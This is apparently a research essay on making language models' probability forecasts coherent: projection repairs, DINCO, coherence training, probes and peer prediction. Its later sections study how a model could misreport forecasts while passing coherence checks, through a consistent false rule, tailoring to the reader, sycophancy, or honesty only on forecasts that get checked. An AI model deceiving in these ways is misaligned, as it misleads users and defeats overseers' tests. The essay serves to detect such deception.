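Isotonic regression is a special case of projection, which replaces any set of answers with the closest coherent set. Let p be the stated answers, p̂ the projected ones and y the outcomes coded 0 or 1, and write ‖·‖² for a sum of squares. Then

‖p̂ − y‖² ≤ ‖p − y‖² − ‖p − p̂‖².

The total squared error falls by at least the sum of the squared changes. For the two pooled rungs, that sum is 2 × 0.025² = 0.00125, which equals the smallest reduction in the table.

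Kotawala's proof comes from standard geometry and uses the angle at p̂ in the triangle formed by p, p̂ and y. Any weighted average of two coherent sets of answers is also coherent, so the line segment from p̂ to y stays inside the coherent set. If the angle at p̂ were less than 90 degrees, a small step along that segment would reach a coherent point closer to p, so p̂ would not be the closest. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

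The argument holds only if y lies in the coherent set, so the outcomes must obey the assumed logic. The two Bitcoin questions discussed earlier, for example, could both resolve as no. Suppose a model gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.50, and a tester who mistakes them for exact complements raises these to 0.40 and 0.60. If both resolve as no, the squared error rises from 0.34 to 0.52. Kotawala suspects the same problem in the groups of questions about A, B and "A or B", some of which had resolved illogically. Repair worsened the Brier score on those groups by 0.0027, although this could be chance (p = 0.07).

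The definition of "closest" depends on the score. With the logarithmic profit that Paleka and colleagues use, the same two rungs would both become about 0.5752, which is almost the same answer. The two methods differ more when probabilities are close to zero or one.

### What range questions change

Pooling the two rungs at 0.575 leaves no probability for a price in the seventies. Yet when asked directly, the model gave that range a probability of 0.20. A projection that includes the three range questions takes this into account:

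| Question | Stated | Repaired from the rungs alone | Repaired from all seven answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 60 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.848 |
| at least 70 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.595 |
| at least 80 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.488 |
| at least 90 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.219 |
| 60 to below 70 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.252 |
| 70 to below 80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.107 |
| 80 to below 90 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.269 |

The range answers separate the 70- and 80-dollar rungs, in the correct order. They also move the 60- and 90-dollar rungs, which broke no rule without the ranges. The total squared error on the seven answers falls by 0.028, whatever the final price is.

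This guarantee covers the seven answers together, not the four rungs alone. If oil ends at 90 dollars or more, the repair raises the squared error on the rungs from 1.043 to 1.059 and lowers it on the ranges from 0.193 to 0.148. The choice of questions therefore affects the repair, because adding many range questions gives the ranges more influence over the result.

The coherent alternative shown earlier for the same answers changed no answer by more than 1/12, but several coherent sets meet that limit. Only one set minimises the sum of squared changes, and the guarantee on squared error applies to that set. It is therefore the better default for repairs, even though it changes one answer by 0.112.

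### Measured gains

The largest gains come from systems that combine several models, where the answers disagree most. Kotawala gave the questions in each group to different models, then compared the combined forecasts with their projections on 1,770 bets whose outcomes were known. Projection lowered the Brier score by 0.018 on average.

To estimate the financial cost of incoherence, Kotawala imagined a bettor who divides a stake among the events in a group in proportion to their stated probabilities. Repairing the forecasts gained this bettor an average of 0.115 nats (units of natural logarithm) per bet, or about 12 percent more money on the event that happened. The average counts the gain as zero for groups that did not have exactly one true event. On the 1,252 bets that did, the gain was 0.168 nats. On those same bets, the gain was only 0.006 nats for bettors who corrected the incoherence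 themselves before betting, with a confidence interval that included zero. The financial benefit therefore depends on a user who would otherwise take contradictory forecasts at face value.

The gains came mostly from the least coherent quarter of the groups, where repair improved the Brier score by 0.054 and the payoff by 0.221 nats. Repair made no measurable difference in the more coherent half. The projection theorem partly guarantees a larger Brier gain where incoherence is larger, but it doesn't guarantee a larger payoff gain, so the payoff result is some evidence that more incoherent forecasts tend to be worse.

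Kotawala also repaired the answers of four models separately, using only each model's own answers. This projection lowered the average Brier score from 0.227 to 0.216. Platt scaling alone, with a curve fitted to outcomes from other questions, lowered it to 0.192, and the two methods together lowered it to 0.189. Projection reduced the squared calibration error by 36 percent, while Platt scaling removed nearly all of it. Projection is therefore more useful when there are no outcomes to fit to, since most of the benefit can come from outcomes when they are available.

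FutureSearch measured smaller gains on its research agents. Its reviewing model improved the Brier scores of all nine agents by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the improvements were individually significant. Agents whose forecasts changed more tended to improve more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, partly because a small change to a forecast can only improve its score slightly. The reviewer also corrected forecasts that broke no rule of probability, so these gains do not measure the value of projection alone.

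Paleka and colleagues had less success with ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, this system generates logically related questions, gets forecasts for them from an underlying model, and adjusts the forecasts until a bettor could no longer make a guaranteed profit from them. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks that the system was built to satisfy, but they did not do better on other kinds of checks and were no more accurate. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total error only for the group as a whole. ArbitrageForecaster uses the group to improve its answer to the original question, and that answer can get worse even when the total error falls. The adjusted answer is also made consistent only with the related questions that the system generated, and a tester may ask different ones.

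### Dividing by the total confidence

When a model gives several alternatives too much probability, another possible repair is to divide each probability by their sum. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) use this idea in a method called DINCO, described in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They suspect that showing a model a claim raises its confidence in that claim, especially when it has little information about the subject. For example, a model that has never encountered an actor might give a 60 percent probability that the actor was born in 1980 and, in another session, a 60 percent probability that the actor was born in 1990.

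DINCO has the model generate claims that compete with its original one, then asks for its confidence in each claim separately. It treats each stated confidence as β times an unobserved underlying confidence, where β is about the same for all the claims. If the underlying confidences sum to one, the stated ones must sum to β, so dividing each by that sum recovers the underlying confidence. A second model reduces the weight of claims that repeat one another or don't contradict the original.

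In a preliminary test on 1,000 trivia questions, the small model Qwen3-8B had higher total confidence, on average, on questions it had answered wrongly. This is evidence that incoherence is associated with error within a single model, at least on factual questions. The full method averages the normalised confidence with the share of repeated answers that agree. Compared with the next best method, it reduced calibration error by an average of 0.099 on one set of trivia questions, 0.092 on a harder set and 0.055 on claims in generated biographies.

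DINCO never divides by a total below one, because the model may have failed to think of the correct alternative. On a ladder, the ranges and the two open-ended tails cover every outcome, so there is no such reason for caution. The right correction still depends on what caused the excess. In the oil example, the probabilities for five non-overlapping ranges summed to 1.15:

| Stated probability | Subtract the same amount from each | Divide by the total | Undo the noise model, d = 0.05 |
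|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.261 | 0.278 |
| 0.25 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.222 |
| 0.20 | 0.170 | 0.174 | 0.167 |

The answers in all three columns are coherent. The first column is the projection of the five answers. The second is right if the model exaggerates every answer by the same factor, and the third is right if the noise theory of Costello and Watts applies.

Only the projection is guaranteed to lower squared error. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to an event and 0.30 to its complement. Division changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, and projection changes them to 0.80 and 0.20. If the event happens, the total squared error rises from 0.10 to 0.125 with division but falls to 0.08 with projection. If the event does not happen, division lowers the error more than projection does.

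### Asking for everything at once

A user who needs a whole distribution can ask for it in one prompt and avoid most repairs. In the earlier experiments, models that saw all the questions together gave nearly coherent answers. Asking jointly can also improve accuracy. In Kotawala's comparison on logically related forecasting questions, separate answers had an average Brier score of 0.220, projection lowered it to 0.208, and joint answers scored 0.153. This may be because related questions make the intended event clearer and lead the model to consider more cases.

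Showing a model existing forecasts and asking it to reconcile them helps less. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a group of questions, the initial forecasts and the rules connecting them, the new forecasts satisfied every rule but were less accurate than the initial ones. In another test, they also gave GPT-5.1 the reasoning behind each forecast but did not list the rules. Accuracy improved by 5.83 percent, while violations of order fell by only 2 percent. A model that sees only the numbers has little basis for deciding which of two contradictory forecasts had better evidence.

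Asking about several thresholds together also doesn't help someone who asks only one question. Andrews and Sarkar used separate sessions for their main test because people usually ask that way. A forecasting service could add the other thresholds without showing them to the user, but two users who asked about different thresholds might still get answers from different distributions unless the service stored the first one.

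### Training on coherence

Training could make the single answers fit together from the start. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes adding the guaranteed betting profit to the training loss. The trainer would write events with known logical relations, ask the model about each, solve the linear program and penalise the model in proportion to the profit. The penalty leaves the model free to adopt any probability distribution. Andrews also suggests having a second model search for questions on which the first is still incoherent, and including several wordings of each question so that the first model can't avoid the penalty by learning one phrasing.

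On the oil ladder, such a penalty would push up the probability of "at least 70" and push down those of "at least 80" and "70 to below 80", all at the same rate, because these are the three tickets in the most profitable bet. It would not push the other four answers up or down until a different bet became the most profitable.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the linear program in reinforcement learning, which usually rewards each reply separately. A trainer would instead give one reward for a model's answers to a whole group of questions, and the reward would be higher when the profit was lower. They hope this would teach the model to think through related events before answering a single question. The linear program computes the reward exactly, so the trainer needs no second model to judge the answers, which may make the reward vary less. However, one reward for 14 answers gives little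 indication of which answer to change.

Both ideas fit a broader programme. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models only become visible when someone compares answers to related inputs. They propose training on

L(θ) + λ E[φ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the usual training objective, φ scores how well a group of answers fits together, E is the average over groups, and λ sets how much consistency counts. For a ladder, φ could be minus the betting profit. They also describe a strict version, which allows only models that meet the consistency requirement, and a version that pulls the model towards the nearest consistent distribution of answers, much as if it were training on its own repaired forecasts.

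Pres and colleagues warn that a model can score well on consistency without being useful, much as Dragonevskiy's collapsed models did. For example, it can become so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore recommend keeping an objective that rewards helpful and specific answers. Consistency training can also reinforce sycophancy, because a model that always leans towards the user's opinion is consistent in one respect. Pres and colleagues cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), in which Africa and Mani found that such training could make sycophancy worse in models built for the experiment.

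There is some reason to expect training to carry over to new questions. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies a related requirement, that a model's forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction as it generates more data for itself. It trains models to give forecasts that agree across horizons and proves that, under certain assumptions, the improvement extends to questions outside the training set. ArbitrageForecaster, which repairs answers at the time of answering, failed on other checks, so repairs of that kind can't be assumed to carry over.

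### What a trained model's coherence is worth

In models without special training, coherence may be a by-product of other skills. Training a model on coherence can let it pass coherence tests without those skills. Yuan and colleagues' experiments show how weakly coherence and those skills can be linked.

They trained a supervisor, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading a group of related questions, the initial forecasts and the reasoning behind them. The training combined three goals of roughly equal weight: a low Brier score on the original questions, few violations, and small changes to the initial forecasts. They then removed one component at a time and compared the results with simpler methods. Negative figures are improvements over the initial forecasts:

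| Method | Brier score | Violations of summing rules | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained supervisor | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Supervisor without the coherence penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Supervisor without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Supervisor shown ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
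| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The coherence penalty made the answers much more coherent but had no measurable effect on accuracy. The small difference in accuracy between the first two rows could easily be chance. Without the forecaster's reasoning, the supervisor lost most of its gain in accuracy but kept almost all of its coherence. Seeing the related questions improved coherence but made no significant difference to the Brier score.

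The last two methods had the fewest violations, but one of them made the forecasts worse. When the GPT-5.1 version that saw the reasoning, two statistical adjustments and the initial forecasts are included, the rank correlation between violations of the summing rules and the Brier score is about 0.2. Across different models, Andrews and Sarkar found a correlation of 0.91 between betting profit and the Brier score. The comparison is loose because all these methods start from one forecaster and the studies measure incoherence differently. Still, it suggests that the relation between coherence and accuracy weakens once people correct for coherence directly.

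Coherence should be better evidence that a model has improved when the training did not reward it. In the experiment described earlier, from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast accurately, and its coherence violations also fell. They used about 52,000 questions that they generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They excluded questions with numerical answers, so the model never practised on thresholds.

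Repairing a model's answers can be an even easier way to pass the test than training the model. Kotawala's projection takes about a millisecond per group, needs no further model calls, and leaves practically no incoherence to detect. It also hides a useful warning, because someone who sees two rungs at 0.575 can't tell that the model had put them in the wrong order. Kotawala cautions that a projected forecast may be confidently wrong on exactly the questions where the underlying answers disagreed most, and recommends reporting the original incoherence alongside ordinary calibration measures.

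The tester needs to know which relations and subjects the coherence training covered. If the model also gives coherent answers on ladders with new subjects, uneven spacing or unfamiliar wording, that would be evidence that it has learned the general rules and not only the practice questions. To find out whether greater coherence improves calibration, a developer could train several copies of one model with coherence penalties of different strengths and compare their calibration error on questions that have since resolved.

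## Whether coherence can show honesty on questions nobody can yet resolve

When a question resolves in ten years, a tester can't compare a model's probability with the outcome, but might still hope to learn whether the model is stating its real estimate. An old idea about witnesses suggests that coherence could help. Someone who remembers an event can answer each question from memory, while someone who invents it has to keep the inventions consistent. Applied to a threshold ladder, the argument is:

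1. An honest model answers every question from one internal estimate of the quantity.
2. That estimate is coherent, so honest answers fit together.
3. In separate sessions a model can't see its other answers, so false answers will tend not to fit together.
4. Answers that fit together are therefore evidence of honesty.

### Does a model have one estimate to report?

Treating a strong model as having one estimate per event seems to be a fair approximation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would have the higher average result. Each case had 16 prompts, of which one asked for a probability, two asked for a rating on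 a five-point scale and 13 asked for a decision.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model that gives each case a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as a degree of belief. They used some of a language model's answers to infer this number and predicted the other answers from it. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Using two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

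These tests covered one event at a time. A ladder also needs the estimates for different thresholds to agree, which is a further requirement.

Separate sessions add another difficulty, because a model's estimate can depend on how it happens to reason. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each one. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an example of a large change within a single decision. The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate an agent's beliefs about a location. Reasoning made these beliefs much less certain, raising their entropy from 0.261 to 1.572, although the agent's next move improved.

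So a model can be honest in every session and still fail the test. Suppose that in the session about whether the oil price will exceed 70 dollars, it reasons mainly about weak demand and arrives at a normal distribution with a mean of 72 dollars and a standard deviation of 15. It honestly answers 0.55. In the session about 80 dollars, it reasons mainly about supply disruptions, arrives at a mean of 84 with the same standard deviation, and honestly answers 0.60. The two answers are inconsistent because the price can't be more likely to exceed 80 dollars than to exceed 70.

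Even a single, stable estimate might break the rules of probability. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that are not fully consistent. They asked language models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and for the probability in each subgroup of such patients. The first figure should equal the average of the others, weighted by how likely each subgroup is. The gap was typically substantially larger for the language models than for a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies, and no language model was consistently the best.

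Probabilities measured inside a model look more coherent. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to estimate the probabilities 12 models gave to statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, both alone and assuming another statement was true. The median change needed to make the estimates coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the domain. But these statements concern settled facts, and a model's estimates of the oil price in 2036 may be less coherent.

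### False answers that fit together

The claim that false answers tend not to fit together fails for a simple kind of misreporting. Suppose a model understates the chance of expensive oil:

| Question | Internal estimate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| at least 60 dollars | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| at least 70 dollars | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| at least 80 dollars | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| at least 90 dollars | 0.20 | 0.10 |
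| 60 to below 70 dollars | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70 to below 80 dollars | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 80 to below 90 dollars | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| below 60 dollars | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The reported answers pass every check. The probabilities fall as the thresholds rise, each range's probability equals the difference between its two rungs, and "below 60" and "at least 60" sum to one. No set of bets against these answers guarantees a profit. If the internal estimates are right, the false report worsens the expected Brier score on the four rungs by 0.028, but nobody can compute the actual score until the price is known.

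The model can stay consistent across sessions without remembering its earlier reports by following the same rule each time. Here the rule is close to "answer as if oil will be ten dollars cheaper", so the model reports its internal estimates for 80 and 90 dollars as its figures for 70 and 80. A model playing an analyst who expects cheap oil might give much the same answers.

Cruder rules are easier to catch. If the model squares every probability, the threshold probabilities stay in order at 0.64, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.04. But the range from 60 to 70 dollars gets 0.06, while the threshold probabilities imply 0.34. If the model multiplies every probability by three quarters, the threshold probabilities and the bounded ranges still fit together. The problem appears only in the lower tail, where "below 60" gets 0.15 and "at least 60" gets 0.60, which sum to 0.75 instead of 1. A tester looking for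 dishonesty should therefore always ask about the tails.

When a model passes a coherence test, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is honest by the pass rate of honest models divided by the pass rate of dishonest ones. In the study by Andrews and Sarkar, the profit for GPT-OSS-120B was below 0.001 on 52 of 100 stock-days. If an honest model passes at that rate, a dishonest one passes only 10 times in 100, and the model is as likely to be honest as not before the test, a pass raises the probability of honesty to 84 percent. But a model that answers from a fixed false forecast, as reliably as an honest model answers from its real one, would also pass 52 times in 100, so a pass would leave the probability at 50 percent.

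Failing a coherence check is weak evidence of dishonesty, because models often fail even when they have no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Paleka and colleagues gave ordinary questions from forecasting platforms to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. It failed 27 percent of the order checks and 60 percent of the additivity checks.

### When the report depends on the question or the reader

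Ladders are better at revealing misreporting that changes from one question to the next. Suppose the model in the table answers honestly except at 80 dollars, where it gives 0.60 instead of 0.35 because a well-known drilling project needs that price to make money. The rungs become 0.80, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.20. The rise from 0.55 to 0.60 shows the tester that something is wrong, but two honest sessions with different reasoning could produce the same reversal.

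If the model's misreporting depends on who is asking, each reader may still get a coherent ladder, so the tester has to compare ladders across readers. The tester writes one set of questions and several short notes about who will read the forecast or what depends on it. One note could name an airline that buys fuel, another an oil exporter planning its budget, and a third an auditor who will check the forecast later. For each version, the tester attaches the same note to every question and asks each question in a fresh session. Two more versions, one without a note and one with an irrelevant remark, show how much the answers vary when the model is told nothing about the reader or the stakes. The irrelevant remark is included because such remarks alone made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent.

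Suppose the exporter gets the internal estimates from the table and the airline gets the reported figures. Neither ladder allows a betting profit by itself, but together they price the same event differently. A bettor can buy half a unit of "at least 60" at 0.60 and sell half a unit at 0.80, for a sure profit of 0.10. The gaps between the four pairs of rungs add up to 0.65, and multiplying by the ten-dollar spacing gives 6.50 dollars. This is roughly how much the expected price differs between the two readers, leaving aside prices below 60 or above 100.

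Chance can also produce a gap, so the tester should repeat each version. With five runs per reader, the ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If the readers made no difference, the real division would give the largest gap about one time in 126.

A larger gap than chance would produce shows that the stated forecast depends on the reader. The model may be deceiving the reader, or it may be suggestible, so that its internal estimate moves too. Dies and colleagues found that some beliefs are easier to move than others. They call a belief stable if the model would still hold it after assuming any of the other statements it doesn't reject. When they challenged the models repeatedly in conversation, less stable beliefs moved more on average than stabler ones with similar initial probabilities in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

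The note may also carry information or change what the model takes the question to mean. An exporter's interest in 90-dollar oil might suggest that such a price is plausible, and a note about a cautious budget might lead the model to give deliberately low figures. The tester can reduce this problem by keeping the reader and the numbers fixed and changing only which outcome would benefit the reader, as Betley and colleagues did with their donations. If the forecast follows the reader's interest in both directions, the mention of a price can't explain the shift. The reader's interest might still have changed what the model believes, as people can come to believe what they want to be true.

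In the nearest existing experiment, Yamin and colleagues asked models for the same medical probabilities with and without telling them that their answers would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honest probabilities. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Those from the smaller Llama 4 Scout changed considerably more. A promise of scoring is a mild incentive, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a reader with a strong interest in the answer.

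### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

A model's choices also give evidence about its estimates. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.20 that oil will be at 80 dollars or more, and is offered a bet that wins three dollars if that happens and loses one dollar otherwise. The bet makes money on average only if the probability is above 0.25, so the model should refuse it if the report is honest. If its internal estimate is 0.35, the bet has an expected gain of 0.40 dollars, and a model that misreports only when asked for a probability might accept it.

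Yamin and colleagues tested this kind of agreement on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They asked the model for a probability in one session, and in another let it diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The stated probability should reflect all the information about the diagnosis that affects the model's choice. Among patients with the same stated probability, the choice should therefore not help predict who has the condition.

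In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choice helped predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for its stated probability, so the choices reflected information missing from the stated probabilities. The improvement was often small. Adding the choice reduced prediction error by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 or 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two reasoning levels. For DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average reduction was not clearly different from zero.

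Yamin and colleagues also checked that choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated this. This test uses only the model's answers, so it can be run on distant forecasts. The search for missing information needs the true diagnoses, and no equivalent exists yet for the oil price in 2036.

Smolin and Wilder's method can be used without knowing outcomes. They described the same decision as a bet, as an explicit probability threshold, and as stated penalties for the two kinds of error, chosen so that all three descriptions called for the same action. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the action was described as a bet. This does not necessarily mean they misstated their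 probabilities, because a person who dislikes risk would also be reluctant to bet.

A tester could offer the model bets on each rung of a ladder and compare the distribution its choices imply with the one it stated. If the two agree, the model isn't changing only the number it reports, but it could still be choosing bets as if a false forecast were true. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests shows only that some rational decision maker with the stated beliefs could have behaved the same way, and that a sophisticated agent could still be misreporting on purpose.

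### Looking for truth inside the model

Researchers have also looked for consistency in a model's internal activations, where a deliberate false report might be easier to detect. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search. This method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", to remove the difference that comes from the words themselves.

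Next it trains a probe to give each text a probability of being true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "yes" text and p⁻ the one for the "no" text. The probe minimizes the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term enforces the complement rule, and the second penalizes the useless solution of giving every text a probability of 0.5. The training uses no labels marking which texts are true. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features in a model other than truth would satisfy the rule.

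The early results were encouraging. Across five models, the probes were right on 71.2 percent of questions on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. Probes trained with correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe therefore seemed to recover information in the model about the correct answers even when the model's own answers were wrong.

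A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the rule cannot single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature h of a question, coded 1 or 0, a probe can give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities sum to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms are zero and the probe gets a perfect score whatever the feature is.

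Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion on whether the review was positive. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment.

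Alice's opinion is the closer parallel to a false forecast. Probabilities on a full ladder must satisfy more rules than a pair of complements, and those extra rules would exclude many arbitrary features, such as a random word attached to each question. But an imagined analyst who expects low oil prices can have perfectly coherent opinions about every rung and range. Farquhar and colleagues expect that separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates will remain a problem for more advanced methods.

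Later work has made the method more stable or easier to understand, but it has not removed this problem, because a character's opinion can still be consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to reduce the influence of distracting features by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) argues for a relative definition of consistency, which turns the search into a problem that linear algebra can solve directly.

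Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough stress test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tried probes and several prompting methods on mathematics problems. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation and changes of tense lowered it much less. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

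Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments that have no correct answer. The methods were about equally confident about both, though ideally they would have been much less confident about the value judgments. A forecast for 2036 will eventually have a correct answer, but a model may be just as unable to work it out now. The researchers warn that such methods can fail silently when nobody has correct answers to check them against.

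*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that answered allies truthfully and rivals falsely, so its results bear directly on tests that vary the reader. A probe trained only on the exchanges with allies, where the model's answer was always the true one, ranked the exchanges with rivals in almost exactly the reverse order of truth. It scored 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the training also included exchanges with rivals, labelled with the truth, the probe scored 1.000. The truth was present in the activations, but finding it required examples in which the model answered falsely and the researchers knew the right answer.

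A tester could build such examples from questions that have already resolved, then apply the probe to questions that won't resolve for a long time. The tester would find it hard to check whether the probe still tracked the model's estimate on those questions, rather than some feature that happened to coincide with truth in the older ones.

### Comparing a model with its peers

Peer prediction scores an answer using other participants' answers instead of the outcome. It grew out of survey methods such as the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to language models, scoring a model by how much its answer helps a third model, called the expert, predict another participant's answer. For example, the first model's answer is informative if reading it raises the probability the expert gives to the other participant's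 answer from 0.50 to 0.65. The paper reports that the method resists deception, even when the expert is weaker than the models it evaluates.

The method examines how different models' answers relate, whereas a ladder examines only one model's answers, so the method could expose a false forecast that is perfectly coherent. But it has two weaknesses that matter for distant questions. Models with similar training may share the same false forecast, and then each one's answer helps to predict the others'. A systematic misreport can also remain informative: if an expert learns that a certain model reports 0.60 whenever its estimate is 0.80, the 0.60 is as useful for prediction as an honest 0.80 would be.

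### Forecasts years ahead

There is little direct evidence on questions about the distant future. On Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return questions, coherence did not visibly decline as the horizon lengthened, with mean profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 at two, five and ten years.

These questions were about distant dates but were not especially difficult. Each was about the return on one trading day, not the total change over the intervening years. A typical day's return in 2036 may resemble one next week, and the prompt gave 60 past returns as a guide. Forecasting the oil price in 2036 is different because uncertainty accumulates over the years. If yearly percentage changes are independent and similar in size, the standard deviation of the total change over ten years is about 3.2 times that over one year. The long-range questions also had extra instructions, so distance may not be why profits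 were higher than for next-day returns.

The question set that Paleka and colleagues built for 2028 covers a wider range of subjects. They describe it as a working prototype for a long-term benchmark. But the link they found between coherence and Brier scores comes from questions that resolved between May and August 2024. They hypothesize that the link extends to longer horizons and better forecasters, but nobody can use the 2028 questions to confirm this until enough of them resolve.

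Some of the link between coherence and accuracy probably carries over to questions that can't yet be resolved, because a model that miscounts, misreads a threshold or is swayed by an irrelevant number will do so whatever the date in the question. But those mistakes may matter less over ten years, when most of the error could come from an unforeseen war or technology. A forecast can be coherent and still be centred on the wrong price. A relation measured over months also may not hold over years. In the measles forecasts of Merrill and colleagues, the relation between capability and forecast quality changed sign as the horizon lengthened.

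Developers can score short-range forecasts within weeks and reward models for accurate probabilities, as some already do, but they must wait ten years to score a forecast for 2036. If a model could tell which forecasts people would check, it might be honest about those and not about the rest. Its record on short-range questions would then come from the conditions in which it had the most reason to be honest.

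Deadline ladders allow a partial test. A tester could ask models today how likely an event is to happen by 2027, by 2029, by 2032 and by 2036, and do the same for many unrelated events. Soon, when the 2027 deadline passes, the tester could check whether the more coherent models were also better calibrated for that date, and then repeat the check at each later deadline. The 2029 results would be some guide to those for 2032, but the models would be long out of use by 2036.

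### What a tester can report

The failure on the earlier oil ladder, with its profit of 1/12, shows that either the model had no single coherent estimate behind its seven answers, or at least one answer misstated that estimate by 0.083 or more. The misstatement may have been an accident. A pass gives no such minimum, because the answers could match the model's estimate exactly or differ from it by any amount.

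| Result | What the tester can report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The answers fit together | One distribution could have produced them, within the stated tolerance | Whether it is the model's own estimate, and whether it is calibrated |
| The answers do not fit together | No single distribution produced them, and the betting profit shows by how much they miss | Which answer is wrong, and whether the model misled anyone |
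| Each reader gets a coherent but different ladder | The forecast depends on the reader, by a measured amount | Whether the model's internal estimate moved too, and which version is closer to it |
| Choices disagree with stated probabilities | The stated probabilities do not fully explain the choices | Whether the cause is misreporting, dislike of risk or the wording of the choice |

The report should also give the model version, the prompt, the number of ladders, the kinds of question, and whether each question had its own session. For a set of ten-year forecasts, a tester might write, "We asked every question in a separate session. On each of 40 ladders, the answers fitted a single distribution to within 0.005 and did not differ measurably between three readers." To call those forecasts honest, the tester would also need evidence that they match the model's internal estimates.
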